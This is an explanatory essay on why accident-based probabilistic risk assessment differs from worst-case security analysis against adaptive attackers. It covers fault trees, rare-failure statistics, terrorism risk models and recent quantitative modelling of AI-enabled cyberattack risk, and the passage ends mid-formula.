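# Probabilistic and worst-case models of security risk: why accident statistics do not carry over to attackers

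## Accidents, attacks and two ways to measure risk

Security risk is the possibility of a loss that someone causes on purpose, such as a burglary or a forged payment, while accident risk is the possibility of a loss that nobody intended. Engineers and insurers estimate accident risk largely from records of past failures, which can be a good guide where conditions stay much the same. Specialists disagree about how far this method applies to attacks, because an attacker can study a system, look for its weakest point and strike there.

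Many industries handle accidents and attacks separately, calling the first safety and the second security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of aviation, where safety rules cover the state of the aircraft and the procedures for flying it, while security measures include passenger screening and stronger cockpit doors. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so negotiators working to reduce nuclear risks had to spell out which one they meant. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the harm is unintended or the result of a deliberate attack. Some cases are harder to classify, such as the casual users Qi and colleagues mention, who feed a chatbot strange inputs out of curiosity or for fun and sometimes break it without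 meaning any harm.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Two nicknames for the difference between accidents and attacks come from *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Anderson and Needham about cryptographic protocols. These are short exchanges of messages by which computers on a network establish who is who. Researchers kept finding mistakes in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol may involve only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham attributed this to an opponent who can alter messages at will. They suggested that writing a protocol for such a network is like programming a computer that gives answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer, and contrasted it with the more common problem of programming Murphy's computer, named after the saying that anything that can go wrong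 will.

They said little about Murphy's computer, which Schneier (2001) described in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*. A program for Murphy's computer has to work despite random errors and mistakes, while a program for Satan's has to work despite an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

Anderson and Needham describe a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight while the central computers were busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine could then check the PIN without contacting the bank. But nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number beside it. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could replace the account number on his own card with someone else's, type his own PIN and take the other customer's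 money. He taught others to do the same. Random damage to a card would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another and leave everything else readable, so a long record of trouble-free withdrawals would have been weak evidence that the system could resist fraud.

Flaws like this can go unnoticed for years. A fault in a protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1982 took twelve years to find, and one in a protocol that Needham designed with Michael Schroeder took seventeen. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) says that programs contain many kinds of bugs, but only the ones that hackers use are a security concern.

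### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

No defence can stop a sufficiently powerful attacker, so defenders begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains how to write one for machine-learning systems. An attacker's goal might be to get a malicious program past a virus detector, in which case harmless programs that set off the alarm may not matter. The threat model also needs to limit the attacker's abilities, because someone who can rewrite the detector's memory has no need to disguise the program. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

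In a worst-case model, the attacker is assumed to know how the defence works, a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down for ciphers in 1883. The only secret the defender may keep is a small one, such as a key, that is easy to replace if it leaks and that nobody can work out by querying the system.

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method to defeat it. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to what he receives. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will usually disagree and Bob will ask for it again. The checksum would also catch a careless forger who changed the message but left the old number in place. An adaptive attacker, however, changes the message and uses the public rule to compute a matching checksum,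 so Bob does not detect the change. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which she cannot recompute because it depends on a secret key. The checksum's excellent record against noise was accurate, but it only measured performance against errors that were not designed to evade the checksum.

This is why Carlini and colleagues regard tests against attackers who know nothing about the defence as a bare minimum. Passing them is weak evidence that the defence will withstand an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

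### Average loss and largest loss

Accidents and attacks suit different ways of measuring risk. Here, x is an input to a system, or more broadly anything that might happen to it, and L(x) is the resulting loss. A probability distribution gives each possible x a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The distribution is static if it does not change in response to the defence. The distribution of rainfall is static, for example, because mending a gutter does not change how much rain falls.

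Expected loss is the average loss, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

E[L(x)] = p(x₁)L(x₁) + p(x₂)L(x₂) + …

The other measure leaves the probabilities out. It is the largest loss over the set S of inputs that the attacker can produce:

max L(x), for x in S

The threat model supplies the set S, and until somebody has stated it the maximum has no definite value.

The average is also easier to estimate than the maximum. Carlini and colleagues observe that testers can often estimate an average by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand inputs from the distribution and taking the mean. Testers can't estimate the maximum this way. They can search for bad inputs and report the worst one they find, but there may be a worse one among the inputs they didn't search.

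The measures can also recommend different choices. Suppose a firm is choosing between two payment programs. The first fails on one input in a billion and loses £1,000,000 when it does. The second fails on one input in a thousand and loses £10. The expected loss per input is a tenth of a penny for the billion-to-one program and a whole penny for the other, so a firm that goes by expected loss buys the billion-to-one program. If an attacker can produce any input at all, the largest loss from a single input is £1,000,000 for that program and only £10 for its rival, and a firm that goes by the largest loss buys the rival. Choosing the defence whose largest possible loss is smallest is the minimax rule, a standard idea in game theory. In symbols, the defender picks the defence d that achieves

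min over d of [ max over x in S of L(d, x) ]

Qi and colleagues describe security objectives as minimax games by nature. They add that security researchers judge defences in a more all-or-nothing way than safety researchers do, often treating one successful adaptive attack as enough to discredit a defence, however many others it stopped.

### One failure in a billion

An example from Carlini and colleagues brings out the gap between the two measures. Imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion, and testers who try it on a million random inputs. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹, so the chance that at least one of the million finds it is

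1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0009995

or just under 0.1%. The testers will almost certainly see a perfect score, and they would see the same perfect score from a system with no fault at all. For an even chance of catching the failure they would need about 693 million tests, and for a 95% chance about three billion.

An attacker who searches for the bad input and finds it can submit it every time, and the system will fail every time. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the expected loss under random inputs is one billionth, and the largest loss is 1. The fault is the same in both cases, and only the process that selects the inputs has changed.

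An attacker's ability to search for failures matters a great deal. An attacker who could only guess at random would face the same odds as the testers. Attackers do better when they have information to guide the search, such as a copy of the program or a score that rises as they get closer to a failure. How much better depends on the system. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), researchers tested software agents on simulated driving and humanoid walking. They trained a predictor of how likely each starting condition was to end in failure and used it to guide the search. This found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing needed. Finding a single failure by random testing could take more resources than training the agent.

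This kind of search is useful even to people who face no attackers. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a strong adversary tries hard to make a system fail and cannot, that is good evidence that chance events will not make it fail either.

### The same fault under different inputs

The selection of inputs can matter enormously even without an attacker. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because five entries were missing from a lookup table inside the chip. Intel estimated that an average user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. IBM estimated that errors could occur as often as once every 24 days and announced that it would stop selling Pentiums. Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt traced the disagreement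 to assumptions about use. Intel had assumed that people feed the chip random data, while IBM and Pratt had assumed that people run random programs, which can produce the numbers that trigger errors in clusters.

In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) gave error rates for different inputs to the same chip with the same defect. With random double-precision numbers, about one division in nine billion went wrong. When he subtracted one millionth from whole numbers below 100, giving the kind of slightly inexact values that rounding produces, about one division in 400 was off by at least one part in a million. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave a wrong answer every time.

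In *Bug Attacks*, Biham, Carmeli and Shamir worked out how an attacker could exploit a processor's multiplication error. They imagined a processor whose only error is in multiplying one particular pair of 32-bit numbers, a and b. The probability that a random 1,024-bit number contains both a and b is about 2⁻⁵⁴, or one in 18 quadrillion, so ordinary messages would almost never trigger the error.

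Their target was RSA, an encryption scheme built on a public number n that is the product of two secret primes, p and the larger q. An attacker who knows a and b writes a message C that contains both of them and lies very close to the square root of n, which puts it between p and q. Many computers decrypt in two halves, one using the remainder of C on division by p and the other using the remainder on division by q. The first remainder no longer contains a and b, but the second is C itself, because C is smaller than q. When the computer squares C in the q half, it has to multiply a by b and gets the wrong result. The final output is therefore correct modulo p but not modulo q. The attacker raises that output to the public exponent and subtracts C, which gives a multiple of p that is not a multiple of q. The greatest common divisor of this number and n is p, so a single well-chosen message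 is enough to break the key. Biham and colleagues knew of nobody who had carried out such an attack, so their work shows that it is possible but does not estimate how often it happens.

### Three positions

Most real systems serve ordinary users and attackers together. Go back to the one-in-a-billion fault and suppose that a share s of all inputs comes from an attacker who has found it, while the rest arrive at random. The failure rate is then

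(1 − s) × 10⁻⁹ + s

If s is one in a million, the system fails about a thousand times as often as it would from accidents alone, and nearly all the failures are deliberate. Random testing gives no information about s, which depends on who wants to attack, whether they have found the fault and what the defender has done to discourage them. The value of s may change as soon as the defender acts.

There are three positions on how to assess the risk of an attack. Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment treat an attack like any other uncertain event, estimate its probability and consequences, and compare defences by expected loss. Supporters of worst-case analysis guard against the most damaging attack that a stated threat model allows, rather than basing a defence on such probabilities. A third group derives the probabilities from a model of the attacker's decision, or hedges across several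 probability distributions that the defender cannot rule out.

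## How accident rates are estimated from past failures

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complicated system is to fail and how much harm the failure would do. Engineers developed it for accidents, especially in nuclear power, where the worst events are too rare to count directly. They break such an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to leave records, then combine the rates of those failures.

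The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was a pioneering probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry itself began using PRA after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. An early calculation that gave a mission an unacceptably low probability of success put NASA off numerical risk analysis until after it lost the Challenger shuttle in 1986.

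Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario s, its probability p and the resulting damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 10,000 people and a one-in-100 chance of killing one person have the same expected loss, but few people would consider them the same risk. They preferred a curve showing the probability of at least a given level of damage, for every level. The Reactor Safety Study had plotted curves like this for air crashes, dam failures and other accidents. Reviewers criticized the study mainly because the curves were very uncertain,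 so Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing a family of curves to show how confident the analysts were.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards. Suppose that a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in every 1,000 years of operation. Two backup pumps should then start, and either one can supply enough water. If both fail, the reactor core overheats, and the containment building has to keep the radioactive material in. The tree branches at each of these points, according to whether the equipment works. Each path through the tree is a scenario, and its frequency is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probabilities along the path.

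A fault tree supplies the probabilities for the branches. It starts from a single failure, which engineers call the top event, and works backwards to the causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) describes two basic connections between causes and effects. At an AND gate, the failure above happens only if all the failures below it happen, while at an OR gate any one of them is enough. For the Minuteman missile, analysts needed only three trees, one for each undesired event, such as the accidental ignition of a motor.

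Once the tree is complete, the analyst looks for its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that causes the top event, but would not if any one of the faults were removed. If the faults are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of the cut set. Adding the probabilities of all the cut sets gives the approximate probability of the top event. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together, but Vesely and colleagues put the error at no more than about 10% when the total is below 0.1.

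### Two backup pumps

The numbers at the bottom of the tree come from failure records. Suppose that pumps of this type break down on standby once every 360,000 hours on average, or about 41 years, and that staff test each pump every 30 days. A fault stays hidden until the next test, which is 360 hours away on average. If repairs take very little time, the probability that a pump is out of order when the pipe breaks is

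(1 ÷ 360,000) × 360 = 0.001

A single plant may have too few failures to give a reliable rate. Kaplan and Garrick therefore use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to combine a plant's own record with experience elsewhere. Their example is a turbine trip, an unexpected shutdown of a turbine. Suppose experience at similar plants suggests two equally likely rates, one trip a year and one trip every five years. The plant then runs for three years without a trip. The chance of this is about 5% at the higher rate and 55% at the lower one, so the probability that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to about 92%.

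With a failure probability of 0.001 for each pump, the fault tree for losing both has one AND gate. If the failures are independent, the probability is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But pumps of the same make, in the same room, may have the same badly fitted part or stand in the same flood. Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both pumps at once. The tree now needs an OR gate, because the plant can lose both pumps through two separate faults or through one shared cause:

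0.00095 × 0.00095 + 0.00005 ≈ 0.000051

This is about 50 times the figure for independent pumps, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. If the containment also fails in one out of every 100 accidents that damage the core, the event tree gives these results:

| Scenario after a pipe break | Yearly frequency with independent pumps | Yearly frequency with 5% shared causes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
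| At least one pump works | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Repairs and lost output |
| Both pumps fail, containment holds | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20 million | Damaged core |
| Both pumps fail, containment fails | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 2 billion | Damaged core and release of radiation |

If the failures were independent, adding a third identical pump would cut the probability of losing all three to one in a billion. If the shared cause would also disable the third pump, the probability would stay at about 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

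Shared causes are easy to overlook. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* describes a military system with three redundant sets of electronics, each in its own aluminium tray inside a bulletproof enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded and sent plastic shards through the other two, so all three sets failed. Vesely and colleagues warn that when only a combination of faults can make a system fail, dependence between the faults can make the true probability of failure much higher than the calculated one. They consider the calculated figure useful mainly for comparing designs.

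### When nothing has failed yet

Fault trees include only the faults that an analyst considers credible. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased one critic of the Reactor Safety Study as worrying less about the scenarios on the list than about those nobody had thought of. They accepted the point but noted that it applied equally to any alternative to reactors. They suggested adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability like that of any other category. There is always some evidence for this estimate, because no accident in the "other" category has happened yet. If one had, it would already be on the list.

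How much is a clean record worth? If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication estimate the upper limit of its risk by dividing 3 by the number of patients, for series of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without the complication cannot conclude that the risk is zero, but can put it below about 3%, because a higher risk would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no complications in 100 operations.

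The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism builds up when analysts combine several bounds. A fault tree that uses 3/n at every branch could therefore overstate the risk considerably.

A clean record can prove little about very rare events, including any unlisted accidents in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. If similar reactors had run for a total of 3,000 years without such an accident, the rule would give an upper bound of one per 1,000 years. That bound is a million times the frequency of core damage in the table for independent pumps. The true frequency may be far lower, but engineers would need other evidence to show it.

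The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, the test would take 34 years.

### Four conditions for using past failures

Failure records are a sound basis for prediction when the process that produces failures is stable, its causes do not change in response to the defence, engineers know how far the failures depend on one another, and there have been enough hours or trials to estimate the rate.

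Failure rates can stop being stable after quite small changes. Vesely and colleagues point out that a four-engine aircraft that has lost an engine is in effect a new system, with different landing characteristics, and that a changed design needs a new analysis. Similarly, a pump's record under one maintenance schedule may not reliably predict its performance under another.

Engineers who work on accidents seldom need to mention the condition that hazards do not respond to defences, because it holds so naturally. If they replace a corroded pipe with a stronger one, this does not cause the corrosion to move to a weaker pipe elsewhere. The change may have side effects, such as extra weight on a support, but engineers can study those as part of the design. An attacker may respond to the change, for instance by attacking a weaker pipe, and can make the other three conditions fail too.

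In the pump example, dependence between failures raised the estimate fifty-fold, even though common causes accounted for only 5% of failures. Limited testing time is a separate problem, because even under perfectly stable conditions, a thousand hours of testing cannot distinguish a system that fails once in a million hours from one that fails once in a billion.

### Software that must almost never fail

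Dependence and exposure can make the method fail even when nobody is attacking. In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered programs such as those that control aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, but like the Pentium, it can contain mistakes that only certain inputs expose. Butler and Finelli set a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That is one failure in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

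Butler and Finelli examined whether testers could save time by tracking how quickly a program improves as programmers correct it. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on less than 0.08% after they removed its sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and extended it to the target, which the program would reach after the removal of 23 bugs. Even if the trend continued that far, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

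Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output on each run. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. At one run per second, this is roughly one system failure in 90 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the probability of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

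Butler and Finelli cite evidence against the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than independence would allow. Separate teams can evidently find the same parts of a problem difficult. These programs failed often enough to study, so the experiment does not show how much dependence there would be among far more reliable ones. Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could show this. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours on average, a century of testing would have about a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure.

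Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-reliable software in the same year. Littlewood had already argued, in a passage that Butler and Finelli quote, that even if a system were that reliable, nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time.

Despite these results, it may still be possible to measure the reliability of some software. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore adds that where it is possible, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also found an exception. If a program receives only one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to 1.32 years. They did not think this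 would help with flight control, where a program may receive ten or more inputs every second.

### Natural faults that resemble attacks

When engineers lack direct evidence, they rely on their judgement of which failures are credible. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, thinks this judgement is poor at the failure rates that safety-critical systems require. He estimates that a typical designer halfway through a career has done less than 5,000 hours of hands-on work with real systems. By the 3/n rule, a designer who has never seen a particular fault in 5,000 hours can conclude only that it occurs less than about six times in 10,000 hours. The usual requirement is between one failure in ten million hours and one in a billion.

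His main example is a failure on the Space Shuttle in May 2008, while ground crews were loading fuel. The Shuttle had four control computers that were supposed to agree. One began to disagree with the other three, a second began to disagree three seconds later, and the remaining two disagreed with each other during troubleshooting. The cause was a cracked diode in a box that sent messages to all four computers, none of which was faulty. The crack made the diode behave like a capacitor and distorted the signal, so different computers could read the same message differently.

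A Byzantine fault presents different symptoms to different observers. Computer scientists named it after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. A traitor might cause such a fault on purpose, but on the Shuttle a cracked diode caused one.

In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a 2016 email exchange with Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, Driscoll argued that when the permitted failure rate is one in ten million or lower, accidental failures are indistinguishable from malicious ones, because nature could also produce the worst attack a human adversary might devise. He concluded that a system properly designed for safety should already withstand attacks that threaten safety, except for coordinated attacks on independent components.

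Johnson thought there were other exceptions. Attackers can try repeatedly and look for weaknesses systematically, and natural faults would have to be very persistent to match them. Driscoll replied that they can be, and that he had seen three-way Byzantine failures occur several times a minute. Johnson answered that planned attacks on critical infrastructure were developing over months with the help of human and digital intelligence, and he doubted that natural faults alone would produce anything similar.

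Driscoll makes a good case for designing against strange faults even where an attacker is unlikely, but his argument is about which faults can occur naturally, and a risk estimate also depends on how often they occur. His own exception matters a lot in the pump example. Even if the pumps are independent and both fail by chance only once in a million demands, that figure does not measure how often somebody will disable both.

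## The case for giving attacks probabilities

Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment accept that records of attacks are poorer than records of pump failures, but they do not think this rules out estimating the probability of an attack. Somebody still has to decide how much to spend on guards and how much on flood barriers, and that decision depends partly on how likely an attack is.

The US Department of Homeland Security faced this problem on a large scale after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment used event trees and expert judgement to compare biological agents terrorists might use. A committee of the US National Academies criticized the method in 2008. Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues (2010) defended using probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*.

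### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The usual starting point is the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × loss if the attack succeeds

The vertical bar means "given", so the middle term is the probability that an attack succeeds if somebody tries it. The formula is a short event tree in which an attempted attack replaces the broken pipe and the defences replace the backup pumps.

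Suppose that a town council owns a chemical store. Its advisers put the probability of an attack in the coming year at 2% and the probability that an attack would succeed at 50%, and a successful attack would cost £40 million. The expected loss is

0.02 × 0.5 × £40,000,000 = £400,000 a year

Guards would cut the probability of success to 20% and the expected loss to £160,000, a saving of £240,000 a year. For the same price, the council could build a flood barrier. A flood has a 1% chance each year and would cost £30 million. The barrier would halve that chance, saving £150,000 a year, so on these figures the guards are the better buy.

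A police officer could rank security projects and an engineer could rank flood projects without agreeing on a unit of measurement, but the council has to compare the two lists because it funds both from a single budget. Expected loss gives it a common scale. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to averages still applies, so a council that particularly fears catastrophes would also need to look at the separate scenarios.

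The advisers only have to judge whether the probability of an attack is above or below 1.25%. At that probability, the guards save 0.0125 × 0.3 × £40 million = £150,000, the same as the barrier. If the council refuses to discuss probabilities and builds the barrier, it is acting as though the probability were below 1.25%. At least when the aim is to reduce average losses, this is a strong argument for stating the probability openly so that other people can challenge it.

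### Probability as a state of knowledge

Ezell and colleagues argue that a probability always expresses a state of knowledge, for accidents as well as attacks. This is their reply to an objection many people would raise, that nobody can know the probability of an attack on the store. An engineer who knows only a pump's make might put its chance of failure at one in 1,000. A coworker who has heard it grinding would give a higher figure, and neither would have made a mistake. Similarly, a terrorist may have chosen his target months ago, so nothing about the attack is random to him, but the defender does not know what he chose and can express that uncertainty as a probability.

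Bayes' theorem works for this kind of uncertainty just as it did for turbine trips. Say an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain group is planning an attack on the store. An informant then reports that the group has obtained a plan of the site. The analyst thinks that such a report would turn up 60% of the time if the group were planning an attack and 10% of the time if it were not. The revised probability is

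(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

or 40%. The calculation is sound whether or not the group is clever, but it depends on the 60% and the 10%, and a group that plants false reports could make both of them wrong.

The obvious difficulty is that attackers respond to defences. Ezell and colleagues argue that analysts can make attack probabilities conditional on the present defences and reassess them when the defences change. They do not have to assume a static distribution. In the town, guards at the chemical store might persuade some attackers to go to a nearby fuel depot instead. Suppose that a successful attack on the depot would cost £20 million, and that the advisers expect the guards to halve the probability of an attack on the store and double it at the depot:

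| Expected yearly loss | Before the guards | With guards, old attack probabilities | With guards, reassessed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical store | 0.02 × 0.5 × £40m = £400,000 | 0.02 × 0.2 × £40m = £160,000 | 0.01 × 0.2 × £40m = £80,000 |
| Fuel depot | 0.01 × 0.5 × £20m = £100,000 | £100,000 | 0.02 × 0.5 × £20m = £200,000 |
| Total | £500,000 | £260,000 | £280,000 |

The guards now save £220,000 rather than £240,000, which is still more than the barrier would save. PRA can therefore account for attackers who change targets, as long as somebody estimates how they will do so. Past attacks don't help much with that estimate if the store has never been guarded. Critics go further and object to the formula itself, because attackers choose where to strike partly based on what the other two terms measure.

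Ezell and colleagues also point out that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. An expert who has no idea how likely an anthrax attack is next year might still judge it twice as likely as a plague attack and four times as likely as a smallpox attack. If these were the only possibilities, these ratios would give anthrax four-sevenths of the total probability, plague two-sevenths and smallpox one-seventh. That is enough to compare a smallpox vaccine with an anthrax vaccine, but to compare either with a flood barrier, the council would still need an absolute probability for at least one of the attacks.

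### A "serious possibility"

Ezell and colleagues argue that describing an attack as "unlikely" or "a real danger" without giving a number is misleading. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, described a famous example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

In 1951, Kent and his colleagues wrote in an official estimate that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of policy planning at the State Department asked Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate. They had all agreed on the wording, but their odds ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to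 80 to 20 in favour.

No invasion came that year, but this does not settle who was right, since an event with an 80% chance should still fail to occur one time in five. Numbers would let someone check a long series of such forecasts to see whether events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. They would also have revealed the board's disagreement before the estimate went out. A number can suggest more precision than its author intended, but an analyst can give a range, such as 50% to 75%, and readers will at least know how wide it is.

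### Applying the method to AI misuse

In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI published two reports that apply this approach to criminals and governments who use AI for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to model nine kinds of attack.

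Murray and colleagues wanted an alternative to capability thresholds, which leading AI companies used in their safety frameworks. Under such a framework, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards if the model scores above a certain level. They object that a test score does not measure harm, so the company cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. By contrast, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators could set a similar limit for AI if they had estimates of expected harm.

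The researchers began by choosing scenarios. From 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, they kept those that were realistic, historically common and likely to become worse with AI. The final nine range from an amateur altering invoices to a leading state's cyber unit stealing missile designs. In the scenario for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, a gang of about ten people copies a firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands around $100,000.

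The researchers then divide each scenario into four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Because these crimes happen many times a year, a frequency replaces the single attack probability in the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula. This frequency is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a year. If 200 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by only 20%, the expected harm would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

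The models calculate an attack's probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, because they assume that a failure at any step ends the attack. An attacker may have to get into a network, gain control of more machines and then encrypt the files. These steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics. If an attack has four steps and each has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the whole attack has a 41% chance. If AI raises each step's chance to 90%, the attack's chance rises to 66%.

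Murray and colleagues next drew up a baseline for attacks without useful AI from incident reports, government statistics and security companies' data, and asked specialists to review it. To check this process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person, and planted errors may be easier to spot than honest ones.

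### Estimating the effect of AI

Nobody has directly measured how much AI increases each factor, so the researchers used test scores as indicators. One test, Cybench, is a set of about 40 hacking puzzles. Another, BountyBench, uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. For each factor, the researchers picked several tasks of increasing difficulty. They asked experts to estimate, for each task, what the factor's value would be if that were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve and attackers had full access to the system.

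Murray and colleagues collected estimates using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The ransomware scenario for smaller firms alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round, because it had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability.

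The discussions show that experts can consider an attacker's incentives when they estimate a frequency. Several thought that AI would save gangs a lot of technical work and let them attack more often. Others doubted that the gangs would want to, since more attacks might attract the police. One expert also pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware business may be getting accepted, which AI does not help much with. One group, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

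To combine the estimates, the researchers turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible yearly harm, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves any tendency that expert has to be consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

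The panel covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers estimated AI's effect by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model (LLM), to answer as five imaginary security experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### What the estimates showed

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They disagreed less about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. Experts did not always give wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group average. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One answer was a third of the baseline figure, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline.

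On the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The model multiplies its factors together, so these differences compound. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were in fact sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. A few very high human estimates also pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

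In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected harm was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. It increased most for amateur invoice fraud, and the simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalized emails and gather information about victims. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms. Part of the simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often very lopsided, with a small chance of enormous values, and Claude tended to replace them with narrower, more even ranges. For quantities, the models calculate the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value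 b:

average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

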